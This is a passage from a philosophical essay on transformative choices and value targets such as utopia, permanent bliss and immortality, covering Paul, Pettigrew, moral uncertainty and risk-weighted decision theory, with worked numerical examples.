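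Besides other people's reports, we can use observation and our own past experience as evidence. Anyone can see that a dog racing along a beach is enjoying itself, without knowing what it is like to be a dog. Someone who has always hated anchovies and soy sauce can predict that she won't enjoy Vegemite, an intensely salty Australian spread. Dougherty and colleagues add that step 2 would rule out far too much. A first date might eventually lead to parenthood, so if nobody could put a value on parenthood in advance, nobody could rationally accept the date.

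These examples refute step 2 as a general claim. Paul accepts that a visitor can rely on what people say about the Mystery Closet, but replies that people disagree much more about experiences like parenthood. They do, but conflicting evidence is a familiar problem that would arise even for experiences we have had before.

Pettigrew deals with disagreement by assigning probabilities to the possible values. Suppose becoming a parent is worth 10 to a tenth of people, 3 to six tenths and −12 to three tenths. Someone who knows only this can use the proportions as probabilities for herself, so the expected value of parenthood for her is 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 − 0.3 × 12, or −0.8. If remaining childless is worth 0, she should remain childless. She can work this out without knowing what being a parent is like.

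Paul objects that a person who chose in this way would be alienated from her own decision, and that "Big Data or Big Morality" would determine her future. She describes Sally, who has always believed that a child would make her happy but decides against having one because surveys suggest otherwise. Paul finds her decision bizarre, but Bykvist doesn't, because Sally wanted a child for the sake of happiness and has learned that having one is a poor way to get it. Dougherty and colleagues suggest that Paul conflates imagining a future from the inside with aiming at what you yourself want. Sally has stopped doing the first, but an authentic choice seems to require only the second.

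The philosopher Sarah Moss defends Paul differently, arguing that we can act on a probability only if we know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on transformative experience illustrates her argument with childbirth. Suppose half the people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who refuse an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural doesn't *know* that her own chance is a half, because she may belong to the group with the lower figure. In Pettigrew's example, belonging to a group with different odds could reverse the decision. If only two tenths of people like her end up at −12, and seven tenths end up at 3, the expected value rises from −0.8 to 0.7.

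Pettigrew argues that this defence fails, partly because it abandons much of what makes Paul's challenge distinctive. It also seems too demanding. A patient can rarely rule out belonging to a small group that reacts badly to a drug, but she can still sensibly go by the overall figures until she learns more. The defence has more force against choosing ideals, because the overall figures would come from a very unusual group. The first people to volunteer for permanent bliss would probably be enthusiasts, and at first they could report only on its early years. An agent can still assign probabilities to the value of the four-hundredth year, but she will have very little evidence for them.

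Where nobody can testify, we have to rely on imagination, and the philosopher Amy Kind thinks Paul underestimates it. Kind argues that we can imagine unfamiliar experiences to varying degrees. Someone who has looked after a baby for an evening can build on that to imagine parenthood, and people with better imaginations will get further. When Elizabeth Harman suggested that raising a much younger sibling can teach a person what parenthood is like, Paul replied that parenthood would then not be transformative for that person. This reply protects Paul's argument only by making it apply to fewer people.

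Villiger reports some evidence for Kind's view, a meta-analysis by Jonathan Mathony and Michael Messerli (2022), which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no less accurately than about familiar ones. But their forecasts about familiar events aren't very good, and nobody has tested forecasts that span a thousand years. A person can imagine a happy month by extending one happy afternoon, but she may leave out things that only happen over much longer periods, such as losing interest in her friends, and she might not notice the omission. In Nomy Arpaly's example, most people who imagine a giraffe drinking coffee don't realise that the coffee will be cold by the time it reaches the stomach.

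### How much of the value lies in the experience?

Kauppinen, in *What's So Great About Experience?*, accepts for the sake of argument that we can't predict what a new life would be like, but argues that this matters less than Paul thinks, because achievement, friendship and meaning usually count for more in a life than the quality of its experiences. When Gauguin left his family to paint in Tahiti, he couldn't have known how it would feel. But he could know that becoming a great artist would be better for him than remaining a mediocre one, and he could estimate his chances. Kauppinen recommends *story-regarding* choices, in which a person asks whether an option builds on her past efforts and commitments in pursuit of something worthwhile.

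He also offers two reasons to worry less about the experience itself. He thinks what matters about an experience is roughly how much happiness it contains, so we don't need to know its exact character. People also overestimate how much events affect their happiness (the impact bias), so the options in a hard choice will probably make them about equally happy in the long run. But this bias may not carry over to a utopia, where almost everything in a person's life would be different.

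The main argument is more useful. Before joining a utopia, an agent could find out whether its residents have real friendships and accomplish anything, even if she couldn't imagine living there. But this doesn't help a hedonist, who would still have exactly the problem Paul describes.

*Transformative Decisions* (Reuter and Messerli 2018) works out how much an unknown experience must matter before ignorance of it prevents a rational choice. In its example, Mary is deciding whether to have a child. Her partner's wishes make up 40% of the decision, costs 35%, and what parenthood would be like 25%. Each of these weights is split between the two options. Her partner very much wants a child, so having one gets the full 0.4, and the costs are evenly balanced, so each option gets 0.175. That gives 0.575 for having a child and 0.175 for not having one. Even if parenthood would feel so bad that all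 of the remaining 0.25 went to not having a child, that option would reach only 0.425. Mary can therefore choose rationally without knowing what parenthood would be like.

In general, people can choose rationally without knowing what an experience is like if the other considerations favour one option by more than the weight of the experience. The other considerations can't do this once the experience makes up more than half of the decision. Reuter and Messerli found that 53 people without children gave the experience an average weight of only 17%, and estimated that people in this position have about a 65% chance of being able to choose rationally. The estimate is somewhat simplified, because they didn't ask which option each consideration favoured and assumed that every combination was equally likely.

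A bigger problem is that the model limits how good or bad the unknown experience could be. Villiger defends Paul's view that an unknown subjective value could always be large enough to outweigh everything else. This seems exaggerated for parenthood, because millions of parents have told us roughly how good and how bad it gets. It is much more plausible when a good or bad experience could continue indefinitely. Mary can decide without knowing what parenthood is like because her other considerations so strongly favor one option, but hardly any consideration would outweigh an eternity of insurmountable boredom.

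### Avoiding the unknown and seeking it out

Even if an agent can put probabilities on the value of an unfamiliar outcome, she may reasonably want to avoid it. Suppose a diner can toss a coin between two familiar dishes, worth 8 and 2 to her, or try durian, which she thinks is equally likely to be worth 8 or 2. Both options have an expected value of 5, so she must be indifferent if she goes by expected value alone. But she might prefer the coin toss because she understands what she would be risking, and that preference doesn't seem irrational.

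Some decision theories allow for this fear of the new. The philosopher Isaac Levi allowed the value of an outcome to be indeterminate, so that a person has a range of values for it rather than a single best estimate. If durian is worth somewhere between 2 and 8 to a diner and pineapple is worth 5, some values in the range favour durian and others favour pineapple. Neither choice is then irrational, and the diner may order pineapple to avoid the worst case. By the same reasoning, someone could decline paradise because she can't tell what it would be like for her.

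This makes refusing paradise permissible, but it doesn't make accepting it a mistake. Fear of the new also isn't always a reason to stay where you are, because staying has unknowns too. A person who declines the elixir of life will probably grow old, become frail and see her friends die, and she doesn't know what those experiences are like either.

Paul recommends almost the opposite policy. She thinks the best response to a transformative choice is to decide whether we want to discover who we will become. In her view, discovery has value whether or not the experience turns out to be good. You can know in advance that becoming a vampire would satisfy your curiosity, even if you can't know whether you would enjoy it.

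Kauppinen uses invented numbers to show why the value of discovery isn't enough to settle the choice. Suppose finding out what it is like to be a parent is worth 10 to him, and missing out on a childless old age subtracts 5, for a total of 5. If he remains childless, he loses 10 and gains 5, for a total of −5. Discovery therefore favours having a child by 10 points. But the experience of parenthood might be worth anything from −100 to 100, and his life without a child between 20 and 60. It would be foolish to ignore differences of that size for the sake of 10 points. He also points out that he would discover something either way, since nobody knows in advance what it is like to grow old without children.

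Villiger also objects that if the unknown quality of an experience can outweigh every other consideration, it should be able to outweigh discovery too. Villiger adds that discovery cannot guide a choice between two transformative options, such as permanent bliss and endless adventure. Bykvist objects that many people, himself included, don't care about discovering what experiences are like.

Discovery is also soon over, which makes it a much weaker reason for choosing an open-ended outcome than for trying something one can leave. A person who enters permanent bliss might learn what it is like within a week, and would then live it forever.

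### When the choice changes the judge

Visitors come out of the Mystery Closet with the same tastes they had when they went in, so their approval shows how people like the newcomer respond. Becoming a vampire changes what a person cares about, so the vampires' approval shows only how vampires respond. Even if you knew exactly how happy you would be as a vampire, you would still have to decide whether to want happiness that depends on caring about different things. Bykvist thinks transformative choices are hard because they change a person's deepest values, not because she doesn't know what the experience will be like.

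The Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described this problem in a 2006 essay on *big decisions*. A big decision changes a person's core beliefs and desires and can't be undone. The values she uses to make the choice are therefore not the ones she will later judge it by, and Ullmann-Margalit concluded that such decisions fall outside ordinary rational choice. She mentions a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, as his friends had when they became parents. He had a child, became as boring as they were, and was happy.

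This man's worry was mistaken if he was afraid of feeling bored, but not if he was afraid of living a boring life and no longer minding. Parfit gives the more extreme example of a young Russian who will one day inherit a fortune and expects that wealth may destroy his socialist ideals. The Russian asks his wife to regard him as having ceased to exist if that happens. It would not comfort him to learn that the rich man will be contented.

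People often try to settle big decisions by predicting which choice they will be glad they made. This works well when they will have learned something by then but will still want the same things. A swimmer hesitating beside a cold lake can remember that she has always been glad once she got in. Elizabeth Harman argued in 2009 that "I'll be glad I did it" can mislead us in other cases, even when the later gladness is reasonable.

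In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) gives the example of Deborah, who wants a baby but is carrying a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. Waiting three months would avoid this risk, but she would have a different child. Deborah knows that if she conceives now, she will love her child and be glad she didn't wait, yet it is clearly better to wait. Her gladness would come from her attachment to that particular child, and she would be just as attached to the other child if she waited. Since she will be glad either way, the prediction gives her no reason to prefer one choice to the other.

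The residents of a utopia could be in a similar position. They would love the people they lived with, most of whom would never have been born in a different world, so they might be glad their world existed even if its founders could easily have created a much better one. Their gladness would be good evidence that they don't find life empty, but weak evidence that the founders chose well.

Frank Arntzenius (2008) proposed a general principle that would support reasoning from future gladness. Roughly, a rational person's present desires should match what she expects her future desires to be. If she thinks she is equally likely to value something at 40 or 80 next year, she should value it at 60 now. The principle also rules out choosing what she already knows she will regret. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible, since someone who is certain that tomorrow's evidence will convince her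 of something may as well believe it today.

The principle is reasonable when her desires will change only because she learns more about what she is choosing. It fails when something will distort them. A man who knows that after five drinks he will want to drive home has no reason to want it while he is sober. It also conflicts with a common attitude to pain. Parfit's examples suggest that most of us would rather have a severe pain behind us than a milder one still to come. Suppose that on Monday a patient has to choose between four hours of pain on Tuesday and one hour on Thursday. She prefers one hour. But she knows that on Wednesday she would prefer to have had the four hours already, so if she matched Monday's desires to Wednesday's, she would choose four times as much pain. (Some philosophers conclude that what is irrational here is caring less about past pain.)

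Some choices also affect what the person will later want. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who could write a novel that meets her present standards. If she writes it, her standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Suppose she would regret writing it by 30 points and regret not writing it by 10. If *p* is the probability that she writes it, her expected later preference for having written it is 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p*, or 10 − 40*p*, which is positive when *p* is below a quarter and negative when *p* is above it. If she follows the principle of choosing what she expects to prefer later, leaning towards either option gives her a reason to lean the other way, so she remains undecided.

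The choice of whether to become a vampire has the reverse structure. If you accept, you will be glad to be a vampire, and if you refuse, you may be just as glad that you stayed human. The principle then supports whichever option you already expect to take.

### Sour grapes in paradise

An *adaptive preference* is one that a person forms by adjusting to her situation, so it may be poor evidence that the situation is good. The philosopher Jon Elster's model was the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. People trapped in poverty or a bad marriage sometimes stop wanting anything better, because it is painful to want what they can't have. The vampires have a similar motive for thinking well of their new condition. They say they would never go back even if they could, but this can't be tested because they have no way back.

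One way to detect an adaptive preference is to make the missing option available again. If someone lowers the branch and the fox still leaves the grapes alone, perhaps he really doesn't like them. This test is impossible when the outcome is irreversible.

A choice can also lead people to approve of it even when sour grapes play no part. Pettigrew discusses a worry that Cass Sunstein and Paul raised about *nudges*, small changes in how options are presented that steer people towards one of them. People's later approval may not show that a nudge was legitimate, because if it led them into a transformative experience, they may approve only because the experience changed their values. The founders of a utopia could make the same mistake if they took its residents' gratitude as proof that they had chosen well.

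But it would be unfair to dismiss everyone who has adapted. Disabled people often rate their lives higher than others expect, and critics such as Elizabeth Barnes object that attributing this to adaptation assumes their lives must really be bad. Adapting to a situation can mean learning what is good about it, so a new parent who comes to enjoy slow walks hasn't necessarily deceived herself about giving up parties.

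The charge of sour grapes also applies to people who reject ideals. Every human being has had to expect death, which gives us all a motive to believe that an endless life would be boring. That motive makes our feeling that immortality sounds tedious weaker evidence, just as the vampires' situation makes their enthusiasm weaker evidence. It doesn't refute Williams, whose argument has to be judged on its premises.

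### Weighing past, present and future selves

If neither the present self nor the future self is the right judge on her own, they might share the decision. Pettigrew reached this view while trying to decide whether to adopt a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he treats himself as a "corporate entity" made up of selves with different values. The selves who would exist if he took an option each score that option by their own values. He multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. If he isn't sure how his values will change, he can assign probabilities to the possible changes, as he did with the unknown value of parenthood.

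In an invented example, a woman is deciding whether to join a community whose members lose their ambition and become deeply contented. Joining scores 20 by her present values and 90 by the values she would have afterwards. Staying as she is scores 60 at both times. If her present self has weight *w* and her future self has weight 1 − *w*, joining is worth 20*w* + 90(1 − *w*), or 90 − 70*w*. Joining is therefore worth more than staying only if *w* is below 3/7, or about 0.43.

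| Weight of the present self | Joining | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 76 | 60 |
| 0.43 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 48 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 34 | 60 |

Past selves can also affect the result. Suppose she was even more ambitious when younger, and would then have scored joining at 10 and staying at 80. With weights of 0.2 for the past, 0.3 for the present and 0.5 for the future, joining gets 53 and staying gets 64. If she leaves out her past self and keeps the other two weights in the same ratio, joining gets about 64 and staying gets 60. So the decision depends on whether an ambition she has partly lost should still count.

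Using the scores assumes that she can compare one self's 90 with another's 60. Paul has objected that such comparisons may not make sense, and the lottery winners' ratings raised the same difficulty. If the contented woman is more generous with high scores, and her 90 equals 70 on the present scale, joining is better only if *w* is below 0.2. If her 90 equals 60 or less, no weight can make joining better. Pettigrew proposes a way to match the two scales, but whether it works is an open question.

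Even with reliable scores, the woman needs some way of choosing *w*. She might count every year equally. If her present values last for one more year and her new ones for the following thirty-nine, her present self gets a weight of only 1/40, and she should join. In an endless life, that weight would shrink to zero. The best target would then be whichever one its future inhabitants would approve of most, however they came to approve, and Peer's exoself would do extremely well by this rule.

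She might instead give less weight to selves who have less in common with her. Parfit defended caring less about one's distant future on these grounds. Suppose she divides an endless life into decades and gives each decade's self a fixed fraction *r* of the weight of the one before. The weights 1, *r*, *r*² and so on add up to 1/(1 − *r*), so the first decade has a share of 1 − *r*. If that decade belongs to her present self and all the others to the contented woman, joining is better only if *r* is above 4/7, or about 0.57. With these weights, her endless later selves don't automatically outweigh her present self. But the same reasoning would also excuse a young person who neglected her pension because she expected to have little in common with her older self.

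A third approach would take account of whether she wants the change. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness above everything, yet he wishes he cared a little more about fun, and he expects to become more like his friend Gail if he spends time with her. He has a good reason to trust his future self's verdict, because he already wants to become that sort of person. Parfit's Russian, by contrast, does not want to become the rich man he may turn into. This approach respects what people care about now, but it also lets someone who disapproves of every possible change give all his future selves no weight and never learn that he was wrong.

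She could also consider how she would acquire the new values. If the community's members become content by discovering that they enjoy gardening more than promotion, their approval deserves more weight than if they take a drug that would make them equally content in a prison. This would deal with the case of Peer, but she would then need to decide which ways of acquiring values are good. Hedonists and objective-list theorists will disagree about the drug, so in choosing how much weight to give each approval, she would again face the evaluative uncertainty that the method was supposed to help with.

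Paul's more basic objection is that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. If the contented woman would be a stranger to the woman now choosing, it is hard to see how the contented woman's happiness could be a matter of self-interest. Chan makes a similar point about Pascal's wager, the argument that we should try to believe in God because heaven would be infinitely good. If faith would turn an unbeliever into someone else, the infinite reward goes to that other person. The objection has less force when a founder or political movement chooses for people who aren't born yet, because those people really are others. How much their future values should count against the founders' present ones is then a moral question.

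An agent may not need to settle on an exact weight. If *P* and *F* are the present and future scores for changing, *S* is the score for staying, and *F* is higher than both, then changing is better whenever *w* is below (*F* − *S*)/(*F* − *P*). If joining the community scored 55 now and 90 afterwards, joining would be better for any weight below about 0.86, and the woman could join without resolving most of these disputes. If it scored 20 now and 65 afterwards, joining would be better only for weights below about 0.11. Her actual scores give a threshold of 0.43, and people with sensible views about the weight will disagree about what she should do.

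## How much should a chance of emptiness count against a target?

Even if the woman deciding whether to join the contented community settles how much her future values should count, she might still worry that life there would prove empty. How likely would that have to be before she should stay where she is? The question is simplest if she has no trial period and can't go back.

### When the stakes are infinite

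Gorman, who doubts that anyone has good reason to bet on staying interested for ever, sets out the choice about the elixir of immortality like this:

| | You would end up insurmountably bored | You would stay engaged for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Take the elixir | −∞ | ∞ |
| Refuse it | 100 | 100 |

The infinities come from adding up years. Gorman assumes that a year of insurmountable boredom has negative value, that a year of meaningful pursuits has positive value, and that a meaningful mortal life has positive but finite value. The totals are infinite only if the value of each year also doesn't fade too quickly, as it does when experiences repeat endlessly.

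If *p* is the probability of boredom, the expected value of the elixir is *p* × (−∞) + (1 − *p*) × ∞. This has no definite value, because an infinite loss and an infinite gain don't add up to any number. That is true even if boredom is very unlikely, since a millionth of −∞ is still −∞. So we can't use this calculation to distinguish an elixir that bores one drinker in a million from one that bores all but one in a million.

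Gorman concludes that we should proceed "very cautiously". But the table gives no reason for caution, since an undefined value is neither higher nor lower than 100. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, think nobody should completely rule out an infinitely good heaven for churchgoers, or infinitely good outcomes from science. If they are right, a mortal who refuses the elixir also has some tiny chance of an infinite gain, and presumably of an infinite loss, so the 100s in the table would be undefined too.

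We can get further by adding up only the first *T* years and letting *T* grow. Suppose an engaged year is worth *g* and a bored year is worth −*b*. If we ignore the good years before boredom sets in, the elixir's expected value over *T* years is *T* × [(1 − *p*)*g* − *pb*]. The part in brackets is positive when *p* is below *g*/(*g* + *b*), and the total then eventually passes 100 and keeps rising. That threshold is a half if a bored year is as bad as an engaged year is good, and a quarter if it is three times as bad. This method makes the probability matter again, but it gives the same advice whether a mortal life is worth 100 or a million.

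According to *Moral Uncertainty*, the standard response to infinite values is to put an upper and a lower limit on how much value anything can have. The book adds that this has severe problems of its own, including that decisions depend oddly on the past. Suppose that *n* good years are worth 1,000 × *n*/(*n* + 100), which never quite reaches 1,000. A person can have 100 more good years for certain, or toss a coin for 1,000 more or none. If she is just starting out, the certain years are worth 500 and the toss about 455, so she should take the certain years. If she has already had 10,000 good years, the certain years bring her total to 990.2 and the toss to an average of 990.5, so she should toss the coin, even though the futures on offer are the same. She could count only the years ahead of her, but then at 10,000 she would take the certain years, abandoning the plan she made when she was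 young to toss the coin at that point.

Limits also produce strange advice when things are going very well. If a society has a value of 999 out of a possible 1,000, its founders should refuse any gamble with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of reducing that to 0, even if winning would multiply the number of flourishing lives by a billion. The lower limit is even harder to accept, because it leads to the same "cheap suffering" as MacAskill's Saturation View. Someone who had been bored for long enough would lose almost nothing by being bored for another million years. Limits make the calculation possible, but the result depends on where someone sets them.

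### How bad would emptiness be?

Suppose a target is worth 1,000 if it stays valuable, and the agent can have a safe 100 instead. If the target has a chance *p* of proving empty, and is then worth *E*, its expected value is 1,000(1 − *p*) + *pE*. This is more than 100 whenever *p* is below 900/(1,000 − *E*).

| Value of the target if it proves empty | Choose the target if the chance of emptiness is below |
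|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| −1,000 | 0.45 |
| −10,000 | 0.08 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that how bad emptiness would be matters as much as how likely it is. An agent should accept an 80% chance of an empty life for a target this good if that life would be worth nothing, but refuse a 50% chance if it would be as bad as the target is good. So two people could agree that a utopia will probably disappoint and still disagree about whether to try for it.

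Felt emptiness and actual emptiness should be scored separately. An eternity of finding life unbearable is clearly terrible, so it should get a large negative score. Peer, carving table legs with delight, is not in a terrible situation even if his life lacks value. Someone who thinks it lacks value might reasonably score it at 0, while a hedonist would give it the full 1,000. Suppose a target has a 50% chance of success, a 20% chance of misery at −1,000 and a 30% chance of contented emptiness at 0. It is worth 300. If the chance of misery is instead 45% and the chance of contented emptiness 5%, the target is worth only 50, and the agent should take the safe 100, even though the total chance of emptiness is the same. An agent should therefore be more reluctant to risk Elina Makropulos's fate than Peer's.

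The value of the alternative matters too. If the safe life were worth 500, the thresholds in the first two rows would fall to 0.5 and 0.25. If the agent's present life were worth −200, because she was ill or enslaved, she should choose the target even if it were certain to be worth 0. Most writers who worry about utopia have had fairly comfortable lives, and a bad bet for them might be a good one for other people.

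A threshold also means the agent may not need a precise probability. If she thinks the chance of emptiness is between 0.1 and 0.4, and that emptiness would be no worse than −1,000, she can choose the target without narrowing the range.

### When the doubt is about value

All these scores leave out evaluative uncertainty. Someone could know exactly how permanent bliss feels and still not know whether hedonism is true. Should that doubt affect her choice?

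The philosopher Brian Weatherson thinks not, at least when only her own good is at stake. He imagines Bob, who could stop at an art gallery on his way home. Bob knows that the art is beautiful and that he won't enjoy it. He thinks it unlikely, but possible, that appreciating beauty is good for people even if they don't enjoy it. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by going straight home. MacAskill and colleagues reply that Bob probably has something more enjoyable to do with the time. They think that if he had two equally long and tiring routes home, and one went past beautiful buildings, he should take that one just in case.

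Their version is convincing, but Bob has nothing to lose in it, so it doesn't show how much he should give up for the sake of a theory he doubts. In another of their cases, Charlie firmly believes in hedonism but gives significant credence to an objective-list theory. He can enter an experience machine that would make his life only slightly more pleasant, but he would lose real friendship and achievement. They think entering would be too risky for him, even if hedonism is true.

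It makes sense to talk about the chances that hedonism is true, even if it is either necessarily true or necessarily false. The thousandth decimal digit of π is also a necessary matter, yet a person who hasn't worked it out can sensibly pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is a 7. We also can't always tell whether we doubt a necessary matter or an ordinary fact. *Moral Uncertainty* describes Sophie, who thinks it wrong to eat an animal that is a person and isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person, and it would be strange if she had to find out before deciding whether to eat chicken. Likewise, someone may feel that the residents of a contented utopia are missing something without knowing whether she doubts their contentment or its value.

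For these reasons, MacAskill and colleagues recommend treating evaluative uncertainty in the same way as empirical uncertainty. The *choiceworthiness* of an option, on a given theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. To maximise *expected choiceworthiness*, the agent multiplies an option's choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in the theory (how likely she thinks it is to be true), adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. In an invented example, she has a credence of 0.4 in hedonism and 0.6 in a rival on which permanent bliss is worthless:

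| | On hedonism (0.4) | On the rival (0.6) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent bliss | 1,000 | 0 | 400 |
| A varied life | 600 | 500 | 540 |

The varied life has the higher expected choiceworthiness. It is also the better choice under a simpler rule, *My Favourite Theory*, which is to do whatever is best on the theory she finds most credible. The two rules give different answers if bliss scores 10,000 on hedonism. Bliss then has an expected choiceworthiness of 4,000, against 540 for the varied life, but she still finds the rival theory more credible, so under the simpler rule she should still choose variety.

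### Following a favourite theory

*In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argued that the simpler rule leads to consistent choices over time and doesn't require comparing scores between theories. The rule also matches the way many people behave, since they call themselves utilitarians or Kantians and try to act accordingly.

But the rule depends on how we count theories. Suppose the agent learns that her rival to hedonism is really two slightly different theories, each with a credence of 0.3. Both rank variety above bliss. Hedonism, at 0.4, is now her favourite theory, so under the rule she should choose bliss, even though she is as confident as before that bliss is worthless. Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two theories as one if she is certain that she will never face a choice on which they disagree. This makes the counting less arbitrary, but it doesn't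 help her if the two versions disagree about another choice she might face.

She could instead choose the *option* most likely to be best. That would be variety, however she divided up the rival. But this rule still ignores how much is at stake. It would require someone to take a drug of contentment if they were 51% confident that it was slightly better than ordinary life and 49% confident that it was a catastrophe.

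One of the rule's original defenders has since abandoned it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, imagines someone who is evenly split between two theories and knows that a new argument will soon raise her credence in one of them to 0.6. She will then choose between an option worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, and an option worth 4 on both. If she follows her favourite theory, she will pick the option worth 5 on it, whichever way the argument goes. But if the first theory is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the argument will favour it, so the expected value of her plan on that theory is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4. The same calculation gives 3.4 on the second theory, so always taking the option worth 4 would be better on both.

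Gustafsson's argument is powerful because it doesn't depend on comparing the theories with each other. He thinks it also counts against choosing the option most likely to be best, and against other rules designed to avoid such comparisons. That makes expected choiceworthiness look more attractive, but only if there is a sensible way to put the theories on one scale.

### Putting two theories on one scale

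Neither hedonism nor its rival determines whether one unit on each theory should count the same. Hedonism may imply that the step from a dull life to a varied one is half as big as the step from a varied life to bliss, but it doesn't supply an exchange rate with theories that hedonists reject. The agent's choice depends on that rate. If each of hedonism's units is worth *k* of the rival's, bliss scores 400*k* in the original example and variety scores 240*k* + 300, so bliss wins if *k* is above 1.875.

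One proposal is to rescale the theories so that every theory's scores have the same spread. In *variance normalisation*, we subtract a theory's average score from each of its scores and divide by the standard deviation. If bliss and variety are the only options, each theory's preferred option then gets 1 and the other gets −1. Variety ends up with 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, and bliss with −0.2. The result is the same whether bliss started at 1,000 or 10,000 on hedonism, so no theory can dominate just because its numbers are large. But the result would also be the same if bliss had started at 601, barely better than variety. Measuring the spread over a much wider range of options would reduce this problem.

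MacAskill and colleagues recommend this method only for theories that can't be compared, because they think more is at stake on some theories than on others. They imagine Meursault, who gradually stops believing that anything matters. Art loses its value for him first, then other people's good, and finally his own happiness. We would naturally say that he sees less and less value in the world. But if we rescaled his beliefs at every step, we would have to say that his own happiness became far more important to him as everything else dropped out, and then suddenly worth nothing.

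Meursault's last view, that every life is equally worthless, is the most extreme form of actual emptiness. It doesn't change how options rank in expected choiceworthiness, because it gives no reason to prefer one to another. A person who thinks there is a 30% chance that nothing matters should choose as she would if she were certain that something does. The fear that *everything* is empty is therefore not an argument against paradise in particular.

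Sometimes a third theory makes it possible to compare two others. In another of their examples, Abel doesn't know whether pleasure, achievement, or both are valuable, but he is sure how he would trade one against the other if both were. He can use that trade-off to compare the theory that only pleasure counts with the theory that only achievement does. This seems the most promising approach to choosing a value target, because many rivals to hedonism include pleasure among the things that are valuable.

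It also changes the example. If the rival values pleasure as much as hedonism does, bliss scores 1,000 on both theories, rather than 0 on the rival. The varied life scores 600 on hedonism and 600 + *X* on the rival, where *X* is the value of its friendships, achievements and other such goods. Its expected choiceworthiness is 600 + 0.6*X*, so it wins if *X* is more than about 667. If bliss contained 10,000 units of pleasure, *X* would have to be more than about 15,667. The original 0 comes from a harsher theory, on which pleasure is worth nothing unless a person takes it in something worthwhile. An agent who fears that bliss would be empty should therefore ask whether she thinks it would have *no* value or would only lack some kinds of value. The second belief is much easier to hold, and it counts much less against bliss.

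### Domination by extreme claims

With the original scores, the agent should choose bliss only if her credence in hedonism is above 5/9. If bliss scores 10,000 on hedonism, she should choose it at any credence above about 5%, and if it scores a million, at any credence above about one in 2,000. A theory she hardly believes can therefore determine her choice if it gives one option a high enough score. This is a serious problem for open-ended outcomes, because making the bliss last longer can raise its score on hedonism without limit.

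If the bliss is endless, its score may be infinite, and any credence above zero is enough to favor it. The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested either accepting this result or giving theories that assign infinite scores a credence of zero or infinitely close to it. *Moral Uncertainty* rejects both suggestions. With a credence of zero, no evidence could change the agent's mind, even if all her intellectual peers came to accept the theory after long reflection. Accepting the result doesn't help, because she should also have some tiny credence in theories on which bliss is infinitely *bad*, and its expected choiceworthiness would then be undefined, like the elixir's.

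MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that infinite stakes cause the same trouble under empirical uncertainty, so whatever solves one problem will probably solve the other. This is a fair defence of their theory, but it doesn't help someone choosing between bliss and variety today. One of their two partial remedies is to treat an extreme theory as only ranking the options, without implying how much better one is than another. The agent can then use a voting rule that gives each option points for the options it beats, so an infinite score gets no extra weight. But she then also ignores differences in stakes that she might have good reason to take seriously.

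The other remedy relies on uncertainty about how to compare value across theories. Suppose that on an extreme theory bliss is infinitely more valuable than friendship. If we assume that this theory and a moderate one agree about the value of friendship, bliss has infinite value on the extreme theory, which then swamps the moderate one. But we could instead assume that they agree about the value of bliss. Bliss then has only finite value on both theories, and friendship is worth next to nothing on the extreme one. An agent who gives some credence to both comparisons won't automatically have to follow the extreme theory. MacAskill and colleagues admit, about a similar case, that the comparison that leads to swamping seems more natural.

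A simpler check, which requires no theory of infinity, is for the agent to ask how she arrived at a very high score if she would choose bliss only because of it. In the example, bliss overtakes variety once its score on hedonism passes 1,350, because 0.4 × 1,350 is 540. If she scored bliss at 10,000 by multiplying the value of one happy day by a very large number of days, she assumed that repetition never reduces value, and she may doubt that assumption more than she doubts hedonism.

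### When is it reasonable to play safe?

Many people would refuse a gamble on paradise even if its expected value were higher than that of the life they have. *When should altruists be financially risk-averse?* explains that people avoid financial risks because money matters less the more of it they have, so securing their basic needs is worth more than a small chance of a second mansion. This usual reason for caution doesn't apply here, because the 1,000 and the 100 are already amounts of value, not money. Anyone who thinks the second half of a utopia is worth less than the first should have given the whole a lower score.

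The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that caution can be rational even when the scores are correct. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak (2012) objects that expected utility theory doesn't let people care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as its worst possible result. A review of her book *Risk and Rationality* gives the example of a 50% chance of winning a million dollars, which on the standard theory adds the same amount to a gamble's value whatever else might happen. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) says rational choice involves a person's attitude to risk as well as her utilities and probabilities.

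*Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) rewrites expected utility in a form that makes her change easy to follow. We start with the worst result, then add each improvement on it, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. A target that is worth 1,000 or *E* therefore has an expected value of *E* + (1 − *p*)(1,000 − *E*). Buchak replaces the probability 1 − *p* with *r*(1 − *p*), where the function *r* represents how much the person cares about chances of doing better than the worst result. If *r* squares the probability, a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%. This makes the agent much less willing to choose the target:

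| Value of the target if it proves empty | Threshold on expected value | Threshold with squared probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| −1,000 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| −10,000 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Risk aversion gives only limited protection against extreme claims. With squared probabilities, bliss totals 160 in the original example and variety totals 516. If bliss scores 10,000 on hedonism, its total is 1,600 and it still wins. Squaring raises the hedonism score at which bliss overtakes variety from 1,350 to 3,225, but a high enough score still puts bliss ahead.

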